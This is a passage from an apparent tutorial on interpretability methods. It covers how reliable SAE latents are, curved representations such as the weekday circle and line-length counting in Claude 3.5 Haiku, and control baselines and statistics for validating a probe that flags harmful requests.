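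These averages are probably better than they would be across all latents. The researchers excluded latents that were rarely active and latents that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples, which removed 79% of the latents in the largest SAEs.

In SAEs that keep only the largest values, a latent can also become inactive because other latents have larger values. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested this with paraphrases on SAEs for GPT-2, looking mainly at rare latents, which are active 0.5% to 5% of the time. Rare latents stayed active on 64.5% of the paraphrases when the SAE kept 32 latents per token, but on 49.7% when it kept 128. The SAE reconstructed the activations more accurately over the same range. A latent's distance from the cut-off largely explained the failures. Latents nearest the cut-off dropped out 94.1%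 of the time, and those farthest from it 0.6%. Adding a term to the training objective that kept active latents ranked above their close competitors raised the sensitivity of rare latents by 8.8 percentage points.

The two sets of results disagree about the cause. Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity in wider SAEs and higher sensitivity in SAEs with more active latents. Huang and colleagues found that width had almost no effect and that sensitivity was lower with more active latents. The choice of examples may explain part of the disagreement. Tian and colleagues drew most of theirs from each latent's strongest activations, which are far from any cut-off, whereas Huang and colleagues also counted weak ones. If so, a latent's strong readings are fairly dependable when a text is reworded without changing its meaning, but its weak readings may vanish.

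## Quantities that one direction cannot represent

The calculations above assume that a property increases along one direction, but this does not hold for some graded properties. A model may represent their values along a curve that bends through several dimensions, and projecting that curve onto one direction can put values in the wrong order or squeeze them together.

### Days of the week on a circle

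Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such a curve in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Activations for the seven days lie around a circle in calendar order, so Sunday is next to Monday. If Monday is at 0° and each day is about 51° further round, the days have these coordinates:

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
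| Along the Monday direction | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| At right angles to it | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.43 | −0.43 | −0.97 | −0.78 |

A projection onto the Monday direction gives Thursday and Friday the same reading. Another direction in the plane would not help, because the projection rises along one half of the circle and falls along the other. The two coordinates together give the angle, which identifies the day.

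To read both coordinates, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map $P$ from the five largest principal components of the activations, $u_i$, to points on a circle:

$$\min_P \sum_i \big\lVert P u_i - \big(\cos \tfrac{2\pi k_i}{7},\ \sin \tfrac{2\pi k_i}{7}\big) \big\rVert^2,$$

where $k_i$ numbers the days from 0 to 6. A place on a map also takes two numbers, but latitude and longitude can vary independently, so a researcher can treat them as two separate features. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. On the circle, a first coordinate of −0.90 leaves only two possibilities for the second, so the coordinates are far from independent.

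The models use the circle for arithmetic with days. On 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answers almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

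When values lie along an open curve, projecting them onto one direction can preserve their order but distort the gaps between them. Suppose ten values lie 20° apart along half a circle of radius 1. On the line through the two ends, the first two values fall at 1.00 and 0.94, and the middle two at 0.17 and −0.17. The middle gap is almost six times the first, and an interference error of 0.1 could easily swap neighbours near the ends.

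Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted smooth curves through the average activations for different answers in Llama 3.1 8B, and similar curves to the model's answer probabilities. For people's ages, distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.999, whereas straight-line distances between activations had a correlation of only 0.36 with distances along the probability curve. Part of the 0.999 correlation is to be expected, because distance along any curve that passes through the ages in order grows with the age gap. The 0.36 correlation is more informative, because it means that two ages can be close together in activation space even when they are far apart along the probability curve.

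### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of a curved representation. ("Manifold" is the mathematical term for curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional relatives.) It explains how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in text with a fixed maximum line width, such as emails, source code and court rulings often have. To predict the line breaks, a model needs the number of characters in the current line, the maximum width and the length of the next word, but its input is a series of tokens with no character counts attached. The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and added new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks with high probability.

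The average layer 2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150 traced a twisting curve. It took six principal components to capture 95% of the variance among these averages, and in the first three the curve looked like a helix. A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 still predicted the count with an $R^2$ (the fraction of variance explained) of 0.985, which on its own would look like strong evidence for a straight direction.

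Both results can be true, just as height alone gives someone's position on a spiral staircase. If counts were evenly spread from 1 to 150, an $R^2$ of 0.985 would leave a typical error of about 5 characters. A set of 150 probes, one for each count, also had a typical error of 5. Someone who wants only the count could therefore use the straight probe, but it would not show how the model uses the curve.

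Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why one dimension would not be enough for the model. First, placing 150 values along one direction, far enough apart to be distinguished despite noise, would require very long vectors for the highest counts, and normalisation would shrink the differences between them. Second, attention heads compare vectors through dot products. If the count and the line width were single numbers, a head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing with no natural point at which to break the line. If they lie on curves instead, a head can rotate the counts relative to the widths so that they match at a chosen offset.

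Several "boundary heads" compare the character count of the current line with the line width. In the residual stream, the probe directions for counts and widths had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After multiplication by a boundary head's weights, the best matches had a similarity close to 1, and each count matched a width slightly larger than itself. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. One head gives similar outputs when 5 characters are left and when 17 are left. Other heads use different offsets, and the heads' summed outputs form a two-dimensional curve that separates the two cases.

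Near the end of the network, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word vary along almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. A boundary fitted to average activations predicted line breaks in real text with an AUC of 0.91.

The researchers also changed the count inside the model. Removing the six-dimensional subspace from an early layer did much more damage to predictions of line breaks than to other predictions. In a more precise test, a line with a 50-character limit had reached 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum", did not fit. They subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count $c$:

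$$h' = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c.$$

They did this at the last two tokens in three neighbouring layers, using a slightly lower count for the earlier token. Changing only the six-dimensional part changed whether the model broke the line.

The model can also miscount without anyone editing its activations. In records of changes to source code, the string "@@" marks a place where counting may need to start again. When the researchers inserted it into the aluminum prompt, heads that normally attend to the previous line break attended partly to "@@", and the model no longer predicted the next line break reliably. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only moderate effects. When the model miscounts, a reading could differ from the true count and still accurately measure the model's own count.

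### Value and confidence from one activation

A curve lets one activation carry two quantities. Let $y$ be the activation's position in the curve's subspace, measured from the centre, and let $c(v)$ be the point on the curve for value $v$. The estimate and the distance from the centre are

$$\hat v = \arg\min_v \lVert y - c(v) \rVert, \qquad r = \lVert y \rVert.$$

Of the days in the table, Thursday is the nearest to an activation at (−0.45, 0.22), which is half the usual distance from the centre. Gurnee and colleagues suggest interpreting the distance from the centre as the model's confidence in its count, though they did not study how the model handles uncertainty.

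Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea on weekdays, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how much more likely one day was than the other. When the two days were equally likely, activations were 21–27% closer to the centre of the circle than when the sentence indicated a single day. Each activation stayed close to the line from the centre to one of the two days, rather than moving round the circle to a point between them.

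An activation between Monday and Tuesday on the circle may not mean "Monday and a half". Engels and colleagues saw activations for "very late on Monday" shift towards Tuesday, and took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but it was at most 6.3° for clock times, compared with 44–60° between neighbouring days. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" shifted activations about as much as clock times did. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted train time by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

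The model thus seems to have seven separate states arranged in a circle. Weekdays are discrete, so the finding may not carry over to continuous quantities such as colour or temperature. But it shows that a smooth curve through average activations is not evidence that the points between those averages mean anything.

### Latents that each cover a range

Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the counting curve through latents. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once, and found ten latents that respond to different ranges of the character count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count grows, and at most counts two latents are active. Place cells in mouse brains divide up physical space similarly.

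The value of any one of these latents is a poor measure of the count because it rises and then falls as the count increases. If a latent peaks at 45 characters and has half its maximum value at both 40 and 50, a reading of half the maximum could mean either count. If the latent that peaks at the next higher count is also active, the count is probably 50. All ten latents together closely reconstruct the curve.

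Dictionaries of three sizes divided the character count into very similar ranges. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports less tidy results for curves representing years, days, colours and other concepts, using five kinds of SAE trained on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Ideally, a curve in three dimensions would need only three latents, the same three for every point. At the other extreme, each latent would cover its own stretch of the curve. The SAEs fell between these extremes, with many overlapping and partly redundant latents. Reconstructing a curve took far more latents than it had dimensions.

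Some sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents that responded to years tracked the last digit, becoming active every ten years, while others tracked the decade. A last-digit latent might give 1985 and 1995 the same high value and 1990 a value of zero. No single latent of this kind can date a text, even if the SAE as a whole preserves the information.

Finding which latents belong together is also difficult. Engels and colleagues found their circles by grouping latents with similar directions, but that method failed to separate the groups in Llama-3.1-8B. Grouping latents by how often they were active together worked better, and it found, without labels, a previously unknown curve for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still regard such grouping as an unreliable workaround.

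### Ordered variables in smaller models

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (July 2026) checked whether the counting result generalises. They studied Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B on four tasks, which involved the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, row and column positions in a table, and the order of magnitude of numbers in text.

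| Variable | Levels | Best test score in each model | Components for 90% of the variance among averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0–10 | Accuracy 0.53–0.57 | 1 |
| Table column | 0–8 | Accuracy 0.98–1.00 | 1 |
| Indentation | 0–5 | Accuracy 0.94–0.95 | 2–3 |
| Table row | 0–14 | Accuracy 0.75–0.82 | 1–4 |
| Order of magnitude | 0–8 | $R^2$ 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 |

Training scores alone would have made the probes look much better. The bracket probes were at least 99% accurate on their training data, probably because they had learned which bracket characters tended to occur at which depth. For numbers, the training $R^2$ was above 0.93 in every model. At one layer of Gemma-2-9B, the training $R^2$ was 0.99 but the test $R^2$ was −2.92, far worse than always guessing the average.

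The component counts also need careful interpretation. One component was enough for bracket depth, which Bassi and Tomar interpret as a one-dimensional curve. Much of that component may only separate "no nesting" from "some nesting", because in Gemma-2-2B depth 0 had its own direction and the averages for depths 2 to 10 pointed in nearly the same direction. Averages can also lie along a curve while the individual activations are widely scattered, as the researchers acknowledge.

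They looked for SAE latents whose activation rises or falls steadily with a number's order of magnitude. They examined the 20 latents that varied most with magnitude, at four layers of each Gemma model, and found none. At the most selective layers, 10 or 12 of the 20 responded mainly to particular magnitudes, in no clear order. A researcher who used one of these latents to measure number size would get readings that were badly out of order.

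In a further test, Bassi and Tomar swapped three main directions between tokens with different values. Probe accuracy fell far more than when they swapped random directions, which shows that the decodable information lies mainly in those three. They did not test whether the swap changed what the models wrote, so their results don't establish whether the models use these curves.

### Where a straight direction works

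Some quantities with an obvious order do vary along a straight direction. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fitted linear ridge probes to Llama-2 activations for the names of places, people and works. On held-out names, the probes for the 70-billion-parameter model had an $R^2$ of 0.91 for locations around the world, 0.84 for the year a historical figure died and 0.89 for the release year of songs, films and books. Nonlinear probes reached 0.93, 0.84 and 0.88, so allowing for curvature barely changed the fit. Both kinds of probe did much worse on places in New York City, where the linear probe had an $R^2$ of 0.36 and the nonlinear one 0.31.

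With a random split, however, the probe might have learned only where each country is, using a separate feature the model has for each one. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was, so guessing gives 0.5. Leaving out a country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe typically put places in the missing country in the right direction on the map but at the wrong distance. The time probes generalised much better. For years of death, leaving out a whole century raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119.

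*Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports similar linear signals in models' output embeddings, which researchers can obtain without access to internal layers.

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, predicted the numbers that Llama 2 13B gives when asked about a person or place. Seven components predicted birth years with an $R^2$ of 0.91, but the $R^2$ for elevation was only 0.43. They also added increasing amounts of single directions to the activation for the philosopher Karl Popper, whose birth year the model correctly gives as 1902. Seven equal steps along one direction gave 1929, 1929, 1957, 1964, 1968, 1968 and 2012. The years never decrease, but their spacing is very uneven, so the direction works as an ordinal scale.

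A straight direction and a curve can coexist, as they do for character counts. The "Manifold Probe" of Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, searches for any function $f$ of the value $v$ that a linear readout can predict:

$$\min_{f,\,w,\,b} \sum_i \big(f(v_i) - w \cdot h_i - b\big)^2,$$

where $f$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and penalties discourage large weights and wiggly functions. After finding one function, the probe looks for others uncorrelated with it. For release years in Llama 2-7b, the most predictable function was almost exactly the year itself, which confirms the straight direction. But functions that pick out single decades were also partly readable, with test $R^2$ values of 0.34 to 0.44. The years therefore advance along one direction while also bending through others. For places in the United States, the best function was easier to predict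 than either latitude or longitude.

### Finding a curve and reading it

The safety team can use its invoice requests to look for a curve. It chooses nine amounts from $20 to $200,000, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and writes each request in nine versions that differ only in the amount. It then subtracts the average of the nine activations from each of them to reduce the effect of the surrounding words. Gupta and colleagues found that in web text, activations for the same weekday were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, mostly because the surrounding words shifted all seven days together. They reduced the scatter to 0.23 by putting every day into the same excerpt and subtracting the average.

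The team uses half of the requests to average the activations for each amount. It plots the averages on the first few principal components and counts how many components explain 90% of their variance. If one component is enough, the team should leave out the lowest amount, $20, and count again, in case that component only separates $20 from the other amounts. Too few requests per amount would leave noise in the averages and inflate the count.

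The team uses the other requests to check whether a linear probe's readings rise from each amount to the next, computing the AUC for each neighbouring pair, such as $2,000 and $6,300. A value well below 0.5 suggests that the curve doubles back between those two amounts.

The team then fits a smooth curve through the averages and compares its errors with the linear probe's on the same held-out requests. If the errors are about equal, the linear probe is the better choice because it has fewer settings to get wrong. For a harder test, the team leaves out one amount, such as $2,000, fits the curve through the other eight, and checks whether it gives roughly $2,000 for the $2,000 requests. If it gives $630 or $6,300 instead, the team should treat the amounts as separate categories and not report values between them. Modell warns that his method may need tens of thousands of examples for a large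 model, or a preliminary reduction to fewer dimensions.

To read a new request, the team runs it with all nine amounts, subtracts the average and finds the nearest point on the curve. On a circle, moving towards the centre doesn't change the nearest point, but on a twisted curve it can make a different part of the curve the nearest. If low confidence shortens the vector, it is safer to choose the point with the highest cosine similarity to the activation and report the length separately. The team should also check that length against how often the model is right. An activation close to the centre has no clear value, and the team should not give a reading for one much further from the curve than the activations from held-out requests were.

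## Comparing a reading with random and untrained controls

A probe that detects harmful requests with 90% accuracy might be reading something the model has learned. It might also be relying on vocabulary or on words memorised from its training examples, or it might have scored well by chance because the team tried many probes. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations, and neither can a convincing label on an SAE latent. Researchers therefore run the same procedure where the effect should be absent and use the result as a control baseline.

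### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found places in the fish's brain that significantly predicted the emotional situations. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on BERT, an older language model, with all its weights replaced by random numbers so that it kept nothing from training. The researchers ran 300 film reviews through this network, averaged the activations over each review, and tested whether the principal components at each layer correlated with whether the review was positive. Some components correlated significantly at the usual 5% level. A simple probe also classified the reviews better than chance.

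Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher tests 650 components, 50 at each of 13 layers, for a correlation with sentiment across 300 reviews. A correlation of 0.11 is enough to pass, and a component unrelated to sentiment has a one in 20 chance of reaching it. Even if all 650 are unrelated, about 32 will pass on average. If the tests are independent, the highest correlation will typically be about 0.19, which could look like a real discovery to anyone who sees only that result.

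The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each component must then pass at a level of about 0.00008, which takes a correlation of about 0.23, and the chance of even one false positive is at most 5%. This is strict when many effects are real. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead aims to keep false positives to an average of 5% of the findings. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ for which

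$$p_{(k)} \leq 0.05\,\frac{k}{m},$$

and accepts the first $k$ results. With either method, $m$ has to include the layers, token positions and latents that the researcher tried and then dropped.

A correction gets rid of the chance correlations, but not necessarily the probe's success. Reviews contain words such as "terrible", and a random network can pass on enough information about them for a probe to use. The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure:

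- **Estimation error:** the result depends on the particular sample or random seed, or comes from uncorrected multiple tests.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly, as a single direction does for the days of the week.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well. If every harmful request in a dataset is also rude, a direction for harm and a direction for rudeness may pass all the same tests.
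- **Mismatch with the claim:** the researcher measures one quantity and makes a claim about another, for example by treating a decodable property as one that the network computes.

The BERT example involves both estimation error and a mismatch. Controls can expose much of the mismatch, but the paper treats non-identifiability as the deeper problem, and getting a better result than on a random network doesn't solve it. To separate harmfulness from politeness in the example above, the researcher would need polite harmful requests and rude harmless ones. Some causal methods have also found apparent explanations in random networks.

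### What each control tests

Each control removes something different, so beating one says little about the others.

| Control | What it removes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The link between activations and labels | Could the procedure get this score by chance? |
| Control task | The meaning of the labels, while each word keeps one label | Could the probe be memorising words? |
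| Word-only classifier | The model's activations | Would the text alone be enough? |
| Random directions | The choice of direction | Would almost any direction do? |
| Untrained network | Everything the model learned | Did training produce the effect? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | The later part of training | When did the effect appear? |
| SAE with frozen random parts | Some of what the SAE learned | Does the score depend on that learning? |

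Shuffling the labels is the simplest control, but the team has to repeat the entire procedure with the shuffled labels, including the choice of layer. Suppose the team tests a probe at each of 43 layers on the same 100 requests, half of them harmful, and reports the best score. With shuffled labels, each layer should score about 50%, but the best score would typically reach 61% if the results were independent. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the actual best score would be lower, and the team can find it directly by running the procedure on shuffled labels.

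Shuffling all the labels can remove patterns that a control should keep. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching with an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Activations from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could beat a control with fully shuffled labels just by recognising the position. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. The real probes beat it in all 50 cases, by average AUC margins of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, which position alone can't explain.

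### Control tasks and selectivity

A flexible probe may learn a task by itself, using the activations only to recognise each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, a language model from before the transformer era, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, so "cat" might be a verb every time it appeared. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them word by word. They defined selectivity as

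$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, yet it learned the meaningless task almost as well. On a harder task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, a similar MLP did slightly better with the random rules (93.0%) than with the real grammar (92.3%). Limiting the number of hidden units helped, but dropout, the most popular way of restraining such probes, did not help consistently.

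A trained and an untrained network also differed much more in selectivity than in accuracy. A linear probe was 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% accurate on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors. Selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained network, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied much more on recognising individual words.

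Later work questioned the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" has the same tag everywhere in a control task, whereas in real English it can be a noun or a verb. The best way to solve the control task is therefore to memorise each word's tag, which makes the task quite unlike the one it is supposed to match. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. Its probing method reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. That gap made it the least selective probe in the study, but the other experiments pointed to the opposite conclusion.

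Every occurrence of a word gets the same random label, and activations usually identify the word, so a high control score can mean that the probe is powerful or that word identity is easy to read from the activations. Selectivity is therefore more informative for comparing probes on the same activations than for comparing layers or models.

### Words and random directions

The safety team should train a classifier that sees only how often each word occurs in a request. If its AUC is 0.93 and the probe's is 0.95, vocabulary may explain most of the probe's success. The team can check this by testing both on requests that share vocabulary but differ in meaning, such as how to kill a process on a computer and how to kill a neighbour without leaving traces on a computer. If the probe still works where the word classifier fails, vocabulary is a less likely explanation for its success.

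Comparing the fitted direction with random ones tests whether the choice of direction matters. Suppose that activations have 4,096 coordinates, each with an independent standard deviation of 1 within each class, and that the average activations of harmful and harmless requests are 4 apart. Along a typical random direction, the gap is 4/64, or about 0.06, which gives an AUC of about 0.52. But in a real model, a few very large coordinates can dominate every projection. If the classes differ in those coordinates, perhaps because harmful requests are longer, most random directions will separate them. The team should use the training data to choose the sign of each random direction, as it did for the fitted direction, and then compare all of them on the test data.

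When researchers add a direction to an activation, the random direction used for comparison needs the same length, but even then the comparison may not be fair. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), which examines the use of SAEs to suppress personal information, points out that a random direction almost certainly leads away from the region where activations normally lie. It might disrupt the model for that reason alone. As a second control for each chosen latent, the researchers added the directions of 20 other live latents from the same SAE, at the same tokens and with the same strength.

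### Untrained networks

An untrained network seems like an ideal control because it can't have learned any concepts, but it still transmits much of its input. Take a layer that only multiplies the input $x$ by a random square matrix $W$. Such a matrix almost always has an inverse, so any linear reading of the input has an exact counterpart after the layer:

$$w \cdot x = (W^{-\top} w) \cdot (Wx).$$

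A linear probe can therefore do as well after the layer as before it, given enough data. Real networks have nonlinear steps, which lose or mix some of the information.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a test. The researchers run the whole procedure on $B$ randomised copies of the network and count how many do at least as well as the trained one. The p-value is

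$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that match or beat the trained network}}{B+1}.$$

If three of 100 copies do at least as well, the value is 4/101, or about 0.04. The smallest possible value with 100 copies is 1/101, and at least 20 copies are needed to get a value below 0.05.

When the test was applied to sentiment probes on BERT with 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing. No layer did significantly better than 100 randomised copies, although the gap grew in later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the copies.

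They also probed Pythia-160m, a small language model, for the locations of places, using data from Gurnee and Tegmark's study. The token embeddings, before any transformer block had processed them, already gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Random blocks lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained blocks raised it slightly. The trained model's final layers were clearly better than the random ones, so training had added something. But anyone who compared those layers only with guessing would have credited them with all the information that was already in the embeddings.

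The test measures what the trained layers add to information that is easy to read from the words anyway, so it doesn't show that BERT's other layers contain no information about parts of speech. The safety team may not care where the information comes from if it wants only a working detector, but what the trained layers add matters a great deal if the team claims that the model has learned a concept of harm.

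Researchers also have to decide which parts to randomise. Randomising only the layers after the embeddings isolates what those layers learned, whereas randomising everything also removes what the embeddings learned. A random rotation of the activations is useful for testing claims about single neurons, since it mixes each neuron's activation with the others. It tests almost nothing about an ordinary linear probe, because the probe can learn weights that compensate for the rotation.

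Partly trained checkpoints, copies of the model saved earlier in training, are less artificial controls than models with random weights. If a probe for harmfulness is as accurate at the first checkpoint as at the last, training can't explain its accuracy. If its accuracy rises sharply at about the time the model starts to refuse harmful requests, that is better evidence of a learned concept, though many other abilities may have improved at the same time.

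### Interpretable latents in random transformers

Untrained networks can also produce latents that look meaningful. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of them. For 100 latents per SAE, a language model wrote a description of each latent, then used that description in a separate call to judge whether highlighted tokens activated it. In many settings, the trained and randomised models scored about the same. The gap was clearer in the smallest model and narrowed in larger ones.

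To test whether the metric could fail, the researchers also fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different input every time it appeared. The scores fell almost to chance. The metric therefore detects consistent responses to tokens, which even a random network can provide.

Latents from random networks often responded to a single word, such as "trainers", "small" or "tasks". Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation spread across different tokens. In the trained model the spread increased in later layers, while in the randomised models it tended to stay low. Only the trained model had many latents that were both active on varied tokens and well explained by their descriptions.

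Several interpretability researchers thought the result showed a weakness in the metric more than in the method. In a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter notes that single-word latents are the easiest to describe and predict. The commenter also quotes *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) had earlier trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights. They too found many single-word latents but could make little sense of the others, and they concluded that training had created richer structure than the text alone provides.

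Toy experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers can preserve, and perhaps amplify, sparse structure already present in the data. An SAE could therefore describe that structure accurately without revealing anything the model had learned. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

Other measures do distinguish trained networks from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* searched for features in individual coordinates of the activations. Its average detection score was 0.801 for the trained Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.608 for a version with random weights. For Mistral 7B, the scores were 0.844 with trained weights and 0.679 with random weights. The paper attributes the random networks' scores above 0.5 to similarities between input embeddings, so 0.5 would have been the wrong baseline for either model.

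### SAEs with frozen random parts

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one tests what the model learned. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead tested what the sparse autoencoder (SAE) learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they kept the trained model and froze parts of the SAE at random values. One baseline had random decoder directions. Another had random encoder directions, which made it largely random which inputs activated each latent. A third, "soft-frozen" baseline let the decoder directions move, but kept their cosine similarity with their random starting points at 0.8 or higher.

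The headline scores were close. Fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 for the interpretability of their latents, 0.72 for probing and 0.72 for causal editing, while the baselines scored 0.87, 0.69 and 0.73. But different baselines produced these scores, as the results for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
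| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No baseline matched the trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on every measure. Across two models, several layers and three random seeds, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at probing in 21 of 30 and at causal editing in 20 of 30. With only three seeds, the tests may have missed real differences in the remaining comparisons.

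The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that point, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. A purely random direction in this model's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02 to that feature. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows a similarity of 0.31, and the scores fell only moderately, to 0.637 for probing and 0.681 for editing.

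The probing result has a problem similar to the dead salmon study's, because testing many candidates produces some good matches by chance. The SAE has 73,728 latents, and the benchmark picks the one that best separates each concept's examples. Some random latents will separate them fairly well, so a good score for the best latent is weak evidence that the SAE has isolated the concept.

The editing benchmark has a different weakness. An edit should change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and leave others alone, such as the language people speak there. The score averages success at the two, so an edit that changes nothing gets about 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One frozen SAE for Llama explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485. A near tie at these layers is therefore very weak evidence about whether training an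 SAE helps.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four SAE types recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. They present all these results as a criticism of the usual metrics, not a judgment on SAEs.

Trained SAEs can clearly outperform a random dictionary on a suitable task. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used latents to match corresponding items, including formal mathematics and terms in different languages, and compared the trained SAE with a random dictionary that had the same number of latents (131,072) and the same sparsity. The researchers decided in advance that their main claim would stand only if the trained SAE was significantly better in at least 12 of 16 comparisons.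 They eventually ran 17, and it was better in 16. The random dictionary did worse than the plain activations, so sparsity alone could not explain the trained SAE's success.

### Reporting a margin over the control

The safety team should report the control's result next to its own, along with the difference and an interval for that difference. Suppose that the probe classifies 92% of 500 held-out requests correctly and the word-only classifier 88%. Their separate 95% intervals, roughly 90–94% and 85–91%, overlap slightly, and someone might conclude that there is no clear difference. But both methods classified the same requests, so the team can compare them case by case. If only the probe was right on $b = 35$ requests and only the word classifier on $c = 15$, the margin and its standard error are

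$$\Delta = \frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{20}{500} = 4\%, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n} \approx 1.4\%.$$

The 95% interval runs from 1.3 to 6.7 percentage points, which is 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. The probe is probably better than the word classifier, but the advantage could be small.

For AUCs, the team can use a bootstrap to get an interval for the difference. The team draws 500 requests at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, calculates both AUCs on that sample and records the difference. It repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. If the data contain several versions of the same request, the team should draw all versions of a request together, because treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow.

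Random controls need many draws, because one shuffle or one untrained network could be unusually good or bad. The team might report an AUC of 0.94 for the trained model, against an average of 0.81 and a maximum of 0.86 over 100 untrained copies. The average margin would be 0.13, with a p-value of 1/101. A bootstrap that resamples both the requests and the untrained copies would give an interval for the margin. If the word-only classifier reaches 0.93 on the same requests, the team should report that too, because the trained model's reading would then beat counting words by only 0.01.

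## Repeating a measurement and reporting it

A probe's result can depend on one set of prompts or one training run even if the probe beats every control. To check for this, the safety team has to change something that should not matter, measure again and see how much the readings differ.

### What can change between two runs

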